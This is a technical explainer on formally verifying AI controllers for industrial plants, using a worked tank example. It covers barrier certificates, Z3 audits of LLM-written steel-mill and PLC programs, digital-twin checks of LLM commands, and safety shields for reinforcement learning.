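Mitsch argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that growing enclosures limit such guarantees to a few seconds in practice, too short to cover much of, for example, a flight of several hours. Guarantees may last longer for slow plants, because errors enter at each control step as well as with elapsed time. The five-second car task has 50 control steps. The tank controller makes one decision a minute, so 50 steps cover 50 minutes, but a plant that runs for months still needs a different kind of proof.

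### Proofs without a time limit

A barrier certificate avoids following the plant step by step, because it describes an invariant. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state, with zero or less marking the states the plant may occupy. Write *x* for the state, *π*(*x*) for the network's command, and *f* for the plant model, which gives the next state. The certificate has to meet three conditions:

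- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*f*(*x*, *π*(*x*), *w*)) ≤ 0 for every disturbance *w* within the bound.

If the plant model runs in continuous time, a sufficient version of the last condition is that *B* is decreasing wherever it equals zero.

For the tank, the three inequalities that describe its safe set provide a certificate:

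*B*(*T*, *u*) = max(*T* − 80, *T* − 78.5 − 5*u*, *T* − 78 − 10*u*)

The one-unit network passes the test from every state in the safe set. If the valve can't open as fast as the network commands, it is opening at full speed, which the earlier section showed to be safe. Otherwise, the new opening is at least 0.1*T* − 7.1, and the next temperature is at most 0.5*T* + 38. Since *T* is at most 80, the next temperature is at most 78 °C, which is safe at any valve position. This algebra proves that the tank never exceeds 80 °C under this network, whereas the interval calculation failed after three minutes.

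A Lyapunov function proves that the plant settles at a target state *x*\*, which is a progress property. It must satisfy

- *V*(*x*\*) = 0, and *V*(*x*) > 0 for every other state
- *V*(*f*(*x*, *π*(*x*))) < *V*(*x*) for every state other than *x*\*

If *V*, *f* and *π* are continuous and the plant stays in a bounded region where these conditions hold, it approaches the target. Near 75 °C, where the tank's valve can keep up with the commands, the distance |*T* − 75| can serve as *V* because it halves every minute without disturbances. With disturbances, the same calculation shows only that the temperature ends up within about one degree of the target.

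Checking a certificate again means determining whether a property holds for all inputs of a fixed function, so tools that verify isolated networks can do it if they can also represent the plant model and *B* or *V*. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems about learned safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 and found six certificates valid and six invalid, so a learned certificate needs a proof before anyone relies on it.

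Another set concerned the stability of a small drone that moves in two dimensions. Two tools resolved all 80 questions, and no other tool resolved more than nine. But the plant model is itself a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations, so the proofs cover the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

The main difficulty is finding a certificate. The tank has only two state variables and a simple equation, but Fink and colleagues describe constructing valid certificates for large nonlinear networks as an open research problem. Mitsch proposes splitting the proof in two. A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a logical argument, first establishes which actions are safe in which states, without considering any network. A network verifier then checks that the network always chooses one of those actions. If the engineers retrain the network,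 they only have to repeat the second proof. The tank's three inequalities can serve as the rule that defines the safe actions.

### Why language models are out of reach

Language models are harder to verify than these controllers. Their size alone is a serious obstacle, since the largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters and large language models have hundreds of billions. They also use the transformer architecture, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and this makes tight bounds harder to obtain than for ReLU units. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 questions about them unanswered. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint that works towards bounds for large GPT models, but the competition included no question about a model that generates text.

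A language model also produces its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and each token is added to the input for the next. A 200-token recovery plan therefore takes 200 passes through the network, and a different early token can change everything after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens. Unlike temperatures, these inputs don't form a range that a few inequalities can describe.

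A safety requirement for a language model is just as hard to express, because nobody has a formula over token probabilities that means "this recovery plan is safe for the reactor". For a neural-network controller, a requirement such as "the valve command is at most 0.6" is an inequality on one output.

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP illustrates the current limits of verification for language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks whether the small network gives the same answer for every point in a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. Two tools answered all 1,080 questions, proving the property in 418 cases and finding violations in 662. But the proofs cover only the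 small network. A further rewording could fall outside the box, and many points inside it may correspond to no sentence.

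## Checking programs and commands written by language models

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model always writes safe instructions, but much of what it writes is short and precise enough to check. A ten-line control program or an instruction to set a valve to 0.3 means the same thing whether a person or a language model wrote it. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) recommends that developers of autonomous systems in general leave the model itself unverified, since it keeps changing with updates, and use a separate component with formally defined rules to check its outputs.

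### A program once, a command every time

Suppose a language model writes this program for the example tank, to run once a minute:

*If the reading is below 79 °C, move the valve to 0.3. Otherwise, open it at full speed.*

To verify the program, an engineer can use a logic solver such as Z3 to search for a counterexample, which would be a temperature, valve opening and disturbance for which the tank is in its safe set now but outside it a minute later. The solver treats these values as unknowns, so it covers all possible values at once. Here it finds no counterexample. The valve opens at full speed if the temperature is 79 °C or higher, or if the valve is too far shut to reach 0.3 within the minute, and opening at full speed always keeps the tank in the safe set. In all other cases the valve is at least 0.3 open by the end of the minute, and the temperature rises to at most 79 + 2 − 1.5 +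 0.5 = 80 °C, which is still in the safe set for a valve that far open.

If the language model had written 79.5 instead of 79, the solver would have found a counterexample. At 79.4 °C with the valve at 0.3, the worst disturbance takes the tank to 80.4 °C.

The engineer has to prove a program safe only once, because the proof covers every reading the program will receive. A single command needs a new check each time, because its safety depends on the tank's current state. For example, "Keep the valve at 0.3 for the next minute" is safe at 78.5 °C but unsafe at 79.4 °C. Each check is easy, since it only tests the tank's three inequalities for one command, but it must finish in time, and the plant needs a fallback if the command fails the check. Plants can therefore use programs for routine control and single commands for faults that nobody wrote a program for.

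### Controllers for a steel mill

Hot rolling thins a steel slab by passing it between rollers several times. Before each pass, a controller sets how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The steel must reach the right thickness, temperature and grain size without overloading the mill. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs to control this process and tested them in a physics simulator. Nearly all the runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025.

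In each round, the model proposed three strategies in words, chose one and wrote it as a program. If the program crashed, the model had up to three attempts to repair it. The simulator ran the program on eight rolling jobs and returned scores for each objective, which the model used to improve the next version. If progress stalled for long enough, the model was prompted for a fundamentally different strategy. The team ran 52 searches with 730 rounds in total. Half of the searches found their best program by the fourth round, and searches of 30 rounds typically took 40 minutes.

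The best program scored 55.5 on average, compared with 41.0 for a hand-written controller with three simple rules. On 81 further jobs, the program missed the target temperature by an average of 7.7 degrees, compared with 38.8 for the hand-written controller. Siboni and colleagues concede that a more carefully engineered controller could narrow the gap.

An engineer can read one such program, but not the dozens that a search can produce. The team therefore built an automatic audit with five layers:

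| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Static checks | Looks for 29 kinds of problem in the program text, such as file access or a possible division by zero |
| Interval analysis | Calculates with ranges to see whether the outputs stay within their bounds |
| Requirements | Defines 11 properties, such as "never remove more than the remaining thickness" |
| Z3 | Tries to prove properties for all inputs within stated ranges |
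| Random testing | Runs the program on 207 inputs to test what Z3 could not prove |

Siboni and colleagues applied the audit to 174 programs, 18 from the search that found the best program and 156 from a separate campaign. For all 174, Z3 proved three safety properties: the thickness reduction is never negative, never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass and never takes the steel below its target thickness. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

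These proofs depend on the list of permitted reductions that the simulator supplies before every pass. The largest permitted reduction is the smallest of three numbers: the mill's limit, 70% of the present thickness, and the thickness still to be removed. If the mill can remove 30 mm and the steel is 12 mm thick with a target of 10 mm, the numbers are 30, 8.4 and 2, so the program may remove at most 2 mm. Any choice from the list therefore has all three properties.

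The software that translates programs for Z3 could not translate the code that picks a reduction from the list in any of the 174 programs, so the proofs cannot depend on that code. The proofs show that the list is safe, and the simulator enforces the list separately. The perfect result therefore reflects a well-designed limit more than the quality of the programs.

The three properties also cover only the controller's actions, not the mill's response. Over the 81 jobs, the best program exceeded the force limit twice and the torque limit 11 times, a total of 13 violations compared with 4 for the simple controller. The score penalised passes that exceeded a limit but did not forbid them, so the search could select a program with some violations if it produced better steel. None of the 11 properties limited force or torque. Proving such a limit would require a model of how strongly the steel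 resists the rollers.

Siboni and colleagues also tried 42 jobs outside the conditions of the search, and the best program did not finish five of them. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm and got as far as 5.400015 mm. It still had to remove 3.400015 mm, but the list allowed only 3.4 mm, so the program did not treat the pass as the last one and requested a cautious 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness stayed the same and the program repeated its request until the job ran out of passes.

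The stalled program broke no safety property, and none of the 11 properties required progress. One more property, requiring the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the list allows a 1 mm pass, would have exposed the fault. Simulating several programs for each job and using the best result also helps. A set of four programs from the same search completed 41 of the 42 jobs, and a set of four from the separate campaign completed all 42, compared with 40 for the hand-written controller.

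### When the audit is wrong

The first version of this audit was not sound. One property requires that thicker steel gets at least as large a reduction as thinner steel, all else being equal. Z3 appeared to prove this for 63 programs, including the best one, but the best program violates it. With a target of 5 mm, it removes 2.0 mm from steel that is 7.00 mm thick but requests only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm.

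The fault was in the translation from Python to Z3's language. The translator could not handle the line that computed the best program's reduction, so it kept the variable's earlier value of 0. Z3 then proved that the reduction never decreases, which was true for the translated program, where it was always 0, but not for the original. The repaired translator marks such values as unknown and leaves the property to random testing, which found violations in 13 programs but missed the one in the best program.

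Another property, about waiting times, compared a fixed formula with itself, so it held for all 174 programs. The corrected version provably holds for 98. The audit also raised false alarms about 22 programs because the lists of permitted actions in its tests differed from the simulator's. The team found these errors only when it ran the audit on the whole collection. Siboni and colleagues conclude that verification tools for generated code need their own tests. For example, an engineer could check whether the tool finds the counterexample in the tank program with the threshold at 79.5 °C.

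Even the repaired proofs apply only if the program finishes normally. The audit found unprotected divisions in 45% of the programs. Some programs crashed when the team set the mill's limit to 60 mm, which is outside the range the audit covers. On a real mill, another controller would have to take over after a crash.

### PLC programs and model checkers

A model checker works out which combinations of stored values a PLC program can reach over repeated scans, under any sequence of inputs. If a combination violates a requirement, the tool returns the inputs that lead to it, and a language model can use them to repair its program.

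Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, LLM4PLC, in which a user guides the language model with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker. The survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM4PLC raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%. In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) automated this process with several AI agents. The system in *AutoPLC* (2024) uses the PLC manufacturer's documentation and reached a pass rate of 78% on the 23 tasks in the Agents4PLC test set.

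These rates come from different tasks and language models. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, compared the methods on the same 117 tasks with the same seven language models. A model checker then judged the finished programs:

| Method | Mean pass rate, seven models | Pass rate with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| SemaPLC without its tools | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
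| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

Model checking while a program is being written was evidently not decisive. Agents4PLC uses it, but AutoPLC did about as well with feedback from a compiler, and SemaPLC did better by reviewing the specification, compiling the program and running it. The methods had different budgets, so small differences between their results mean little. Model checking matters more at the end, when it is used to decide which programs to accept. If the checker is sound and programs must satisfy every safety property, a pass rate of 80% only means that one program in five has to be revised.

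The pass rates in the table are based on a weaker standard, because a program passed if at least 80% of its properties held. Each task has about five properties, so a program could pass while violating one, and that one could be an interlock.

The comparison cautiously counted undecided properties as failures. In a separate sample, 32 programs contained timers, and the model checker could not decide any of their properties, mostly because it did not support the patterns in the code or could not translate them. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, 2026) presents a newer tool that handled programs with up to eight timer variables. It was 400 to 2,000 times faster than the method the older tool uses for proofs without a time limit. However, a faster solver doesn't help with code that a tool cannot translate, and the evaluation covers only eight programs.

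A proof also applies only to the exact text that the tool checked. SemaPLC therefore cancels all earlier results whenever the program changes, and it confirms that the delivered file is identical to the last version that compiled. The robot maker KUKA has built a version of the system into its engineering software. According to internal project reports, the system cut development time by 45%, but this figure does not measure the safety of the programs.

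### Properties with the same mistake as the program

Someone also has to write the properties. Before the comparison, PLC engineers reviewed the 117 tasks and found defects in the pass criteria of 43, including wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are true of every program.

If a language model writes both a program and the properties it is checked against, it can make the same mistake in both. Kim and colleagues found such a case when they tested an adapted version of Agents4PLC on a machine that hands a workpiece to a receiver. The program waited for confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece before releasing it, but the receiver could get it only after the release, so the machine waited for ever. The generated properties required the same impossible order, so the program passed the check.

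Running the program in a simulated plant can expose such a mistake, because the simulated sensors respond to what the machine does. Kim and colleagues used this approach to test programs for 100 tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the cases that involved a single basic function, but only 25% of those in which independent jobs shared equipment. In the harder motion-control cases, 65% of the runs broke a safety constraint. None of the four published methods they added for generating and checking programs consistently improved the results. Other recent models also did poorly on the hard cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed nearly every easy case, but only 5% of the hard motion-control cases and 17% of the hard material-handling cases.

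Test results also depend on how often the test checks the outputs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared the outputs of generated programs with those of reference programs after every scan. Across eight models and four methods, 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% matched the reference throughout. Of 157 programs with wrong outputs, checking only the last scan would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

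In one example, a program had to shift four stored bits by one place. It overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value spread to all four places. The outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset made them match the reference again. Even a brief error like this can matter in a plant if it starts a sequence that continues after the outputs are correct again.

Chen and colleagues' own method achieved the highest success rate for GPT-5.5, 87%. It generates five programs, repairs those that do not compile and selects one using tests that the same model wrote beforehand. The tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the programs, so they help to choose a better program but don't prove it correct.

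Testing a program in a simulated plant covers only the cases that someone runs, while model checking covers all inputs. However, the simulation includes the machine's response, and a model checker includes it only if someone adds a plant model, which usually increases the number of states the checker has to explore.

### Testing commands in a digital twin

To check a language model's commands during a fault, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, test each proposed response in a digital twin, a simulation model that receives current data from the plant. Their system works in five steps:

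1. Monitoring software detects and identifies the fault.
2. A language model plans a route back to acceptable operation, using a database of the plant's equipment, states and permitted transitions. It then turns the plan into commands or setpoints.
3. The digital twin simulates the commands, starting from the plant's present condition and including the fault.
4. A validator with fixed rules checks the simulated course against interlocks, operating limits, valve and pump speeds and a maximum recovery time.
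5. If a check fails, the language model receives a description of the violation and tries again. If no plan passes in time, a safety fallback takes over.

Vyas and colleagues tested the system on two simulated plants. The first fills and empties four connected tanks in sequence, and the second is a cooled reactor. They used two small, inexpensive language models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025:

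| Plant | Model | Successful runs | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tanks | GPT-4.1-mini | 60 of 60 | 32.7 s |
| Four tanks | GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 60 | 40.7 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | 28 of 30 | 51.9 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 30 | 43.3 s |

The results for the individual faults in the four-tank plant add up to only 50 runs per model, with 50 and 41 successes. The other ten runs probably had no fault, so the totals may slightly overstate how well the models handled faults.

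The older model's errors in the four-tank plant were mostly unnecessary actions. It always activated the pumps and valves it needed, but when the main pump was degraded, it often switched that pump on as well. In that scenario, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. After feedback from the validator, 44% of the runs that needed correction succeeded. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost shut, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs after an average of about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and no correction helped it.

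In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the plant kept running, so a failed run was not necessarily an accident. The success rates therefore measure how often the language model is useful, while safety depends on the twin, the validator and the fallback. Newer models would probably trigger the fallback less often, but they would not make the check any stronger.

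Repeated attempts are harmless if the validator is sound. But a validator that relies on an imperfect simulation may occasionally accept a bad plan, and each attempt adds to that risk. If it accepts 1% of bad plans and the language model submits five bad ones, the chance that it accepts at least one is nearly 5%, provided the errors are independent.

### What one simulated run leaves unproved

A simulation covers one starting state, one fault and one course of disturbances. Suppose the example tank is at 79 °C with the valve at 0.2, and a language model proposes opening the valve to 0.4 for three minutes. Without disturbances, the simulated temperature stays at 79 °C and the plan passes. Under the worst disturbance, the readings are 79.5, 80 and 80.5 °C, so the plan can break the limit.

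Simulating a few random disturbances may not expose the problem. If each minute's disturbance is independent of the others and equally likely to take any value within the bound, the chance of a breach in the three minutes is 1 in 48. There is therefore about an 81% chance that ten random simulations would all pass.

For this tank, one simulation can prove a plan safe. A larger disturbance always makes the tank hotter, so a run with the highest disturbance every minute covers all the others. If the plan passes that run and the tank ends in its safe set, the plan is safe under the model's assumptions. Many plants have no single worst case. For example, a reactor may have to stay within a temperature range, and a disturbance that lowers the temperature may raise the liquid level. A proof then has to follow sets of states, and the growing enclosures around those sets make reachability analysis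 difficult.

The simulation can also contain the wrong fault. If the tank's valve is stuck at 0.2 but the twin simulates one that still moves, a command to open it to 0.4 holds the simulated temperature at 79 °C. The real tank warms by one degree a minute and reaches 81 °C after two minutes, even without disturbances. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the twin can test a plan only against faults modelled beforehand and must represent the plant well. Their tests also assumed that the monitoring software had identified the fault correctly. Because the plant was a simulation, the results provide little evidence about errors in the twin.

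They suggest allowing for such errors with wider safety margins or interval bounds, which would bring the check closer to a proof. They also rule out processes that need a response within milliseconds, and even in a slower plant an approved command can arrive too late. Misra and colleagues note that several research systems now combine language models with simulation or fixed checks, but nobody has compared these systems yet across independently developed plants.

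*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) relies less on simulating every plan. The language model occasionally adjusts targets, while a fast, verified controller keeps the plant stable. The paper treats a wrong target as a disturbance and calculates how far it can push the plant. The tank's local controller, described earlier, changes the valve opening by at most 0.2 per degree of setpoint error, so an error of up to two degrees changes the opening by at most 0.4.

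This calculation is useful only if the error has a limit, and a hallucinated setpoint could be wrong by 50 degrees. Du and Chan assume that large errors are unlikely, so their guarantee is probabilistic at best. They call the result a design template, not a theorem, and consider the lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. A clamp, such as the tank's setpoint cap of 77.5 °C, replaces their assumption with a fixed limit.

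## Shields that block unsafe actions

A fixed cap on the tank's setpoint must be low enough for the worst situation, so it is lower than most situations require. A shield instead has a separate limit for each state of the plant. Engineers compute in advance which actions are safe in each state, and during operation the shield blocks all others. The computation uses only the safety requirement and a plant model, so the same shield works with any AI, including one that is still learning.

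### Computing the safe set

The usual method needs a finite model, in which every quantity takes one of a limited number of values. For the example tank, let the valve have six positions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each minute the AI may close it by one position, leave it, or open it by one. If the disturbance is −0.5, 0 or +0.5 °C, the temperature moves in steps of half a degree.

The method then models control as a game between the AI and its environment. Each minute, the AI picks a valve position and the environment picks a disturbance. The environment wins if the temperature ever exceeds 80 °C. The safe set consists of the states from which the AI can prevent this forever, whatever disturbances the environment picks.

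To find these states, the algorithm works backwards, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains. It first marks every state that violates the requirement. In each round it then marks every state in which all of the AI's actions give the environment a way into a marked state. When a round marks nothing new, the algorithm has reached a fixed point, and the unmarked states are the safe set. For the tank this takes three rounds:

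| Round | Newly marked states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All states above 80 °C | They violate the requirement |
| 1 | 79, 79.5 and 80 °C with the valve shut; 80 °C with the valve at 0.2 | Even if the valve opens, the tank can pass 80 °C within a minute |
| 2 | 78.5 °C with the valve shut | If the valve opens, the tank can reach 80 °C with the valve at 0.2, a state marked in round 1 |
| 3 | None | |

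A formula gives the same answer. Let *R*(*u*) be how much further the temperature can rise if the valve opens at full speed from position *u* and the disturbance is at its worst. From a shut valve the tank rises by 1.5 degrees and then 0.5, so *R*(0) = 2. Similarly *R*(0.2) = 0.5, and from 0.4 upwards *R*(*u*) = 0. The safe set is

*T* ≤ 80 − *R*(*u*)

For valve positions between the steps, *R*(*u*) is the largest of 0, 1.5 − 5*u* and 2 − 10*u*, which gives the three inequalities in the earlier sections.

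An action is safe if the tank stays in the safe set even under the worst disturbance. The tank's whole shield therefore fits in a small table, which applies to any position the valve can reach within the minute:

| Proposed valve position | Safe at temperatures up to |
|---|---|
| 0 (shut) | 75.5 °C |
| 0.2 | 78 °C |
| 0.4 | 79.5 °C |
| 0.6 or more | 80 °C |

Suppose the tank is at 77.4 °C with the valve shut, and the AI proposes to keep it shut. A check that looks only one minute ahead would accept this, because the next reading is at most 79.9 °C. In the worst case, the tank would then breach the limit even if the valve opened at full speed, reaching 81.4 °C and then 81.9 °C. Even with no disturbance, it would reach 80.4 °C. The shield rejects the proposal because 77.4 is above 75.5, and allows a valve position of 0.2 instead. The tank then reaches at most 78.9 °C, which is below the safe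 limit of 79.5 °C for that position.

Few plants fit a grid as neatly as this tank. Engineers usually divide the range of states into cells and treat a whole cell as dangerous if any state in it is dangerous. With cells one degree wide, rounding adds half a degree to each of the tank's worst-case rises. The limit falls from 78 to 77 °C with the valve shut, and from 79.5 to 79 °C with the valve at 0.2. The coarser shield is still sound, but it rejects more safe actions.

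### The first shields for learning agents

Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for conventional systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. One test case was a simulated hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent had to learn to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

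The game for this tank has 602 states: 100 one-litre levels combined with six valve conditions, plus one state for a violation and one for behaviour outside the model. Computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the specification requires the level to stay at or below 99. The tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds without inflow, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4.

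Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a system with such a shield never violates the requirement as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation. Blocking less without losing the guarantee therefore requires a more precise model.

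Learning agents found an optimal way to run the water tank with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In a small game modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first round onwards. Each shield took at most seven seconds to compute. Because the simulations matched their models, the proof already ruled out safety violations by the shielded agents, so the faster learning is the more informative result.

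### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A longer version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. For the tank at 77.4 °C with the valve shut, a preemptive shield would offer only 0.2. A post-posed shield would receive the command "stay shut" and send 0.2 to the valve.

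Preemptive and post-posed shields give the same safety guarantee but affect learning differently. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, which several popular ones do. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm but can mislead it. If the AI proposes keeping the valve shut and the shield opens it to 0.2, the tank uses coolant. An algorithm that attributes this coolant use to the proposed action wrongly learns that keeping the valve shut uses coolant. Attributing the result to the action the plant carried out avoids this error.

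Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalising an action the shield blocked or giving it the reward of the action that replaced it. With either method, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route.

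Engineers may also want to add a shield to an AI that has already finished training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared this with using the shield during training. Its agents controlled a car that had to follow another as closely as possible without a collision. Agents given the shield only after training had an average penalty of 11,371, compared with 6,912 for agents trained with it, a 39% reduction. Choosing the replacement actions more cleverly reduced the penalty for agents shielded after training by only 5%, and the shield then had to intervene 29% more often.

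The likely reason is that an agent trained without a shield builds its strategy around actions that the shield later blocks. A plant that adds a shield to a trained agent should therefore expect to lose some of the savings, though retraining with the shield in place may recover them. Brorholt and colleagues also tried replacing the shield with penalties of up to 1,000 per violation. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations but did not guarantee safety.

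A shield can also slow learning. An agent that never encounters an unsafe state may learn less about its task, and a very restrictive shield can keep it from finding good strategies.

### Allowing a small risk

The guarantee described so far is absolute, in that no violation is possible within the model. But the calculation treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. If the model of the tank allows the valve to stick shut at any moment, the calculation assumes that it will stick at the worst one, and the shield may find no safe state at all.

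A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities to keep the risk below a chosen limit. Given unlimited time, any event with a constant chance of occurring at each step will eventually occur, so engineers often limit the risk over a fixed number of steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course in 5% of its moves. When the permitted risk over 20 steps was zero, the drone learned to fly around a building. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it took a shorter path between the buildings, earned more reward and learned faster.

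The simplest rule for such a shield allows an action if the risk from that moment on can still stay below the limit. It ignores risks already taken, a weakness the article acknowledges. Suppose the limit is 1% per shift and a time-saving move causes a violation in 0.8% of cases. The rule allows the move every time, but after ten such moves in one shift, the chance of at least one violation is 7.7%.

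Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by treating risk as a budget. The shield keeps track of the remaining budget *y*. When the AI proposes an action, it must also say what budget *v*(*s*′) it wants to have left in each state *s*′ that could come next. If *P*(*s*′) is the probability of that state, the shield requires

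Σ *P*(*s*′) *v*(*s*′) ≤ *y*

Each *v*(*s*′) must also be at least the risk that remains in *s*′ under the safest possible behaviour, which is 1 if *s*′ already violates the requirement. In the example, the first risky move must satisfy 0.008 × 1 + 0.992*v* ≤ 0.01, so the remaining budget *v* is at most 0.2%, down from 1%. The move carries a 0.8% risk, so the AI can't make it again in that shift.

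With this rule, the total probability of a violation stays within the limit over unlimited time, both during training and afterwards. If the shield uses the exact minimum risks, the best policy within the limit also remains available. In tests with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the agents stayed within the limit throughout. On four navigation tasks, they reached or nearly reached the maximum reward within 100,000 training steps. Learning was slightly slower than without a shield on most tasks and much slower on two, where the direct route ran past lava and the agent had to find a detour. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes the engineers know the probabilities exactly.

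### When the probabilities are estimates

In a real plant, the probabilities come from data. If a valve move has never caused a violation in 100 trials, the best single estimate of its risk is zero, and a shield based on that estimate would allow the move any number of times. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the risk extends to 3.6%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield on such intervals and assumes the worst probabilities within them. All the intervals must contain their true probabilities at the same time, so each must be wider than it would be alone. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and 95% confidence overall, the interval for the move with 100 clean trials extends to about 10%, and it would extend to only 0.05% after 20,000 clean trials.

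The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. When a shield did exist, it was overcautious at first, but as the data grew, the agents' rewards approached those earned under a shield with exact probabilities. Agents using shields based on single estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each evaluation measured safety over only 15 test runs, too few to confirm a small risk, so confidence in the robust shields rests on the proof.

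This guarantee is probabilistic, and there is also up to a 5% chance that the data are misleading and the promised limit may not hold. It also requires some knowledge of events that never occurred in the data. Engineers must either know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least a certain probability. That assumption is hard to justify for a plant, where the most dangerous faults can be extremely rare. The experiments took their samples from a simulator, so a plant that follows the same procedure also relies on its simulator to reproduce the real transition frequencies.

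### Incomplete measurements

A shield also needs information about the plant's current state. If the sensors measure only part of that state, the shield can list every state that fits the readings so far and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined such shields with modern learning algorithms.

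Suppose the tank's thermometer fails when the temperature is 75 °C and the valve is at 0.4. If the valve stays there, the true temperature may drift by up to 0.5 °C a minute in either direction, so after nine minutes it could be anywhere between 70.5 and 79.5 °C. The shield allows the valve to stay at 0.4 for a tenth minute, but then requires a larger opening because the tank could be at 80 °C.

The guarantee is absolute if the model includes every transition that can really happen. The shield needs no probabilities, and extra transitions in the model only make it block more actions than necessary. However, deciding whether a safe strategy exists is EXPTIME-complete, which means the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The finite tank model has 246 states between 60 and 80 °C, which can form about 10⁷⁴ different lists of possible states. Practical methods avoid going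 through them all, but they are not guaranteed to be fast on a given plant.

Carr and colleagues found that agents trained without a shield sometimes acted unsafely, even when they received the list of possible states. Shielded agents were safe throughout and often learned faster. Carr and colleagues also suggest gradually switching off an overcautious shield once the agent has learned from it, when reaching a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not dangerous. This does not suit an industrial plant with a real temperature limit, because switching off the shield removes the absolute guarantee.

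### Continuous plants and sampled models

The tank's equation makes it easy to calculate where each state can lead. For a hybrid system, such as a plant whose pumps switch on and off, this calculation can be very slow or even impossible. Brorholt and colleagues replace it with simulation. They divide the states into cells, simulate every action from evenly spaced points in each cell, and record which cells the plant reaches. They then solve the safety game using these recorded transitions.

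Two of the test cases are industrial. An oil pump must keep the volume in a storage vessel between two limits while consumption follows a 20-second pattern with random variations. An electronic converter must turn 10 volts into 15 and stay within half a volt of the target. The pump's finest grid had 1.1 million cells, and computing the shield took 32 minutes with two points per dimension and 5 hours 23 minutes with four. The converter's finest grid had 7 million cells, and computing the shield took between 16 minutes and 1 hour 19 minutes.

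The team tested each shield with an agent that acted at random, which challenges a shield more than a trained agent would. A million runs produced no violations, so with 99% confidence at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. This guarantee is only statistical, because a simulation from a few points can miss a transition. It would also still allow more than one violation a year if each run lasts two minutes, as in the paper's measurements of the pump's performance, because a year contains about 263,000 such runs.

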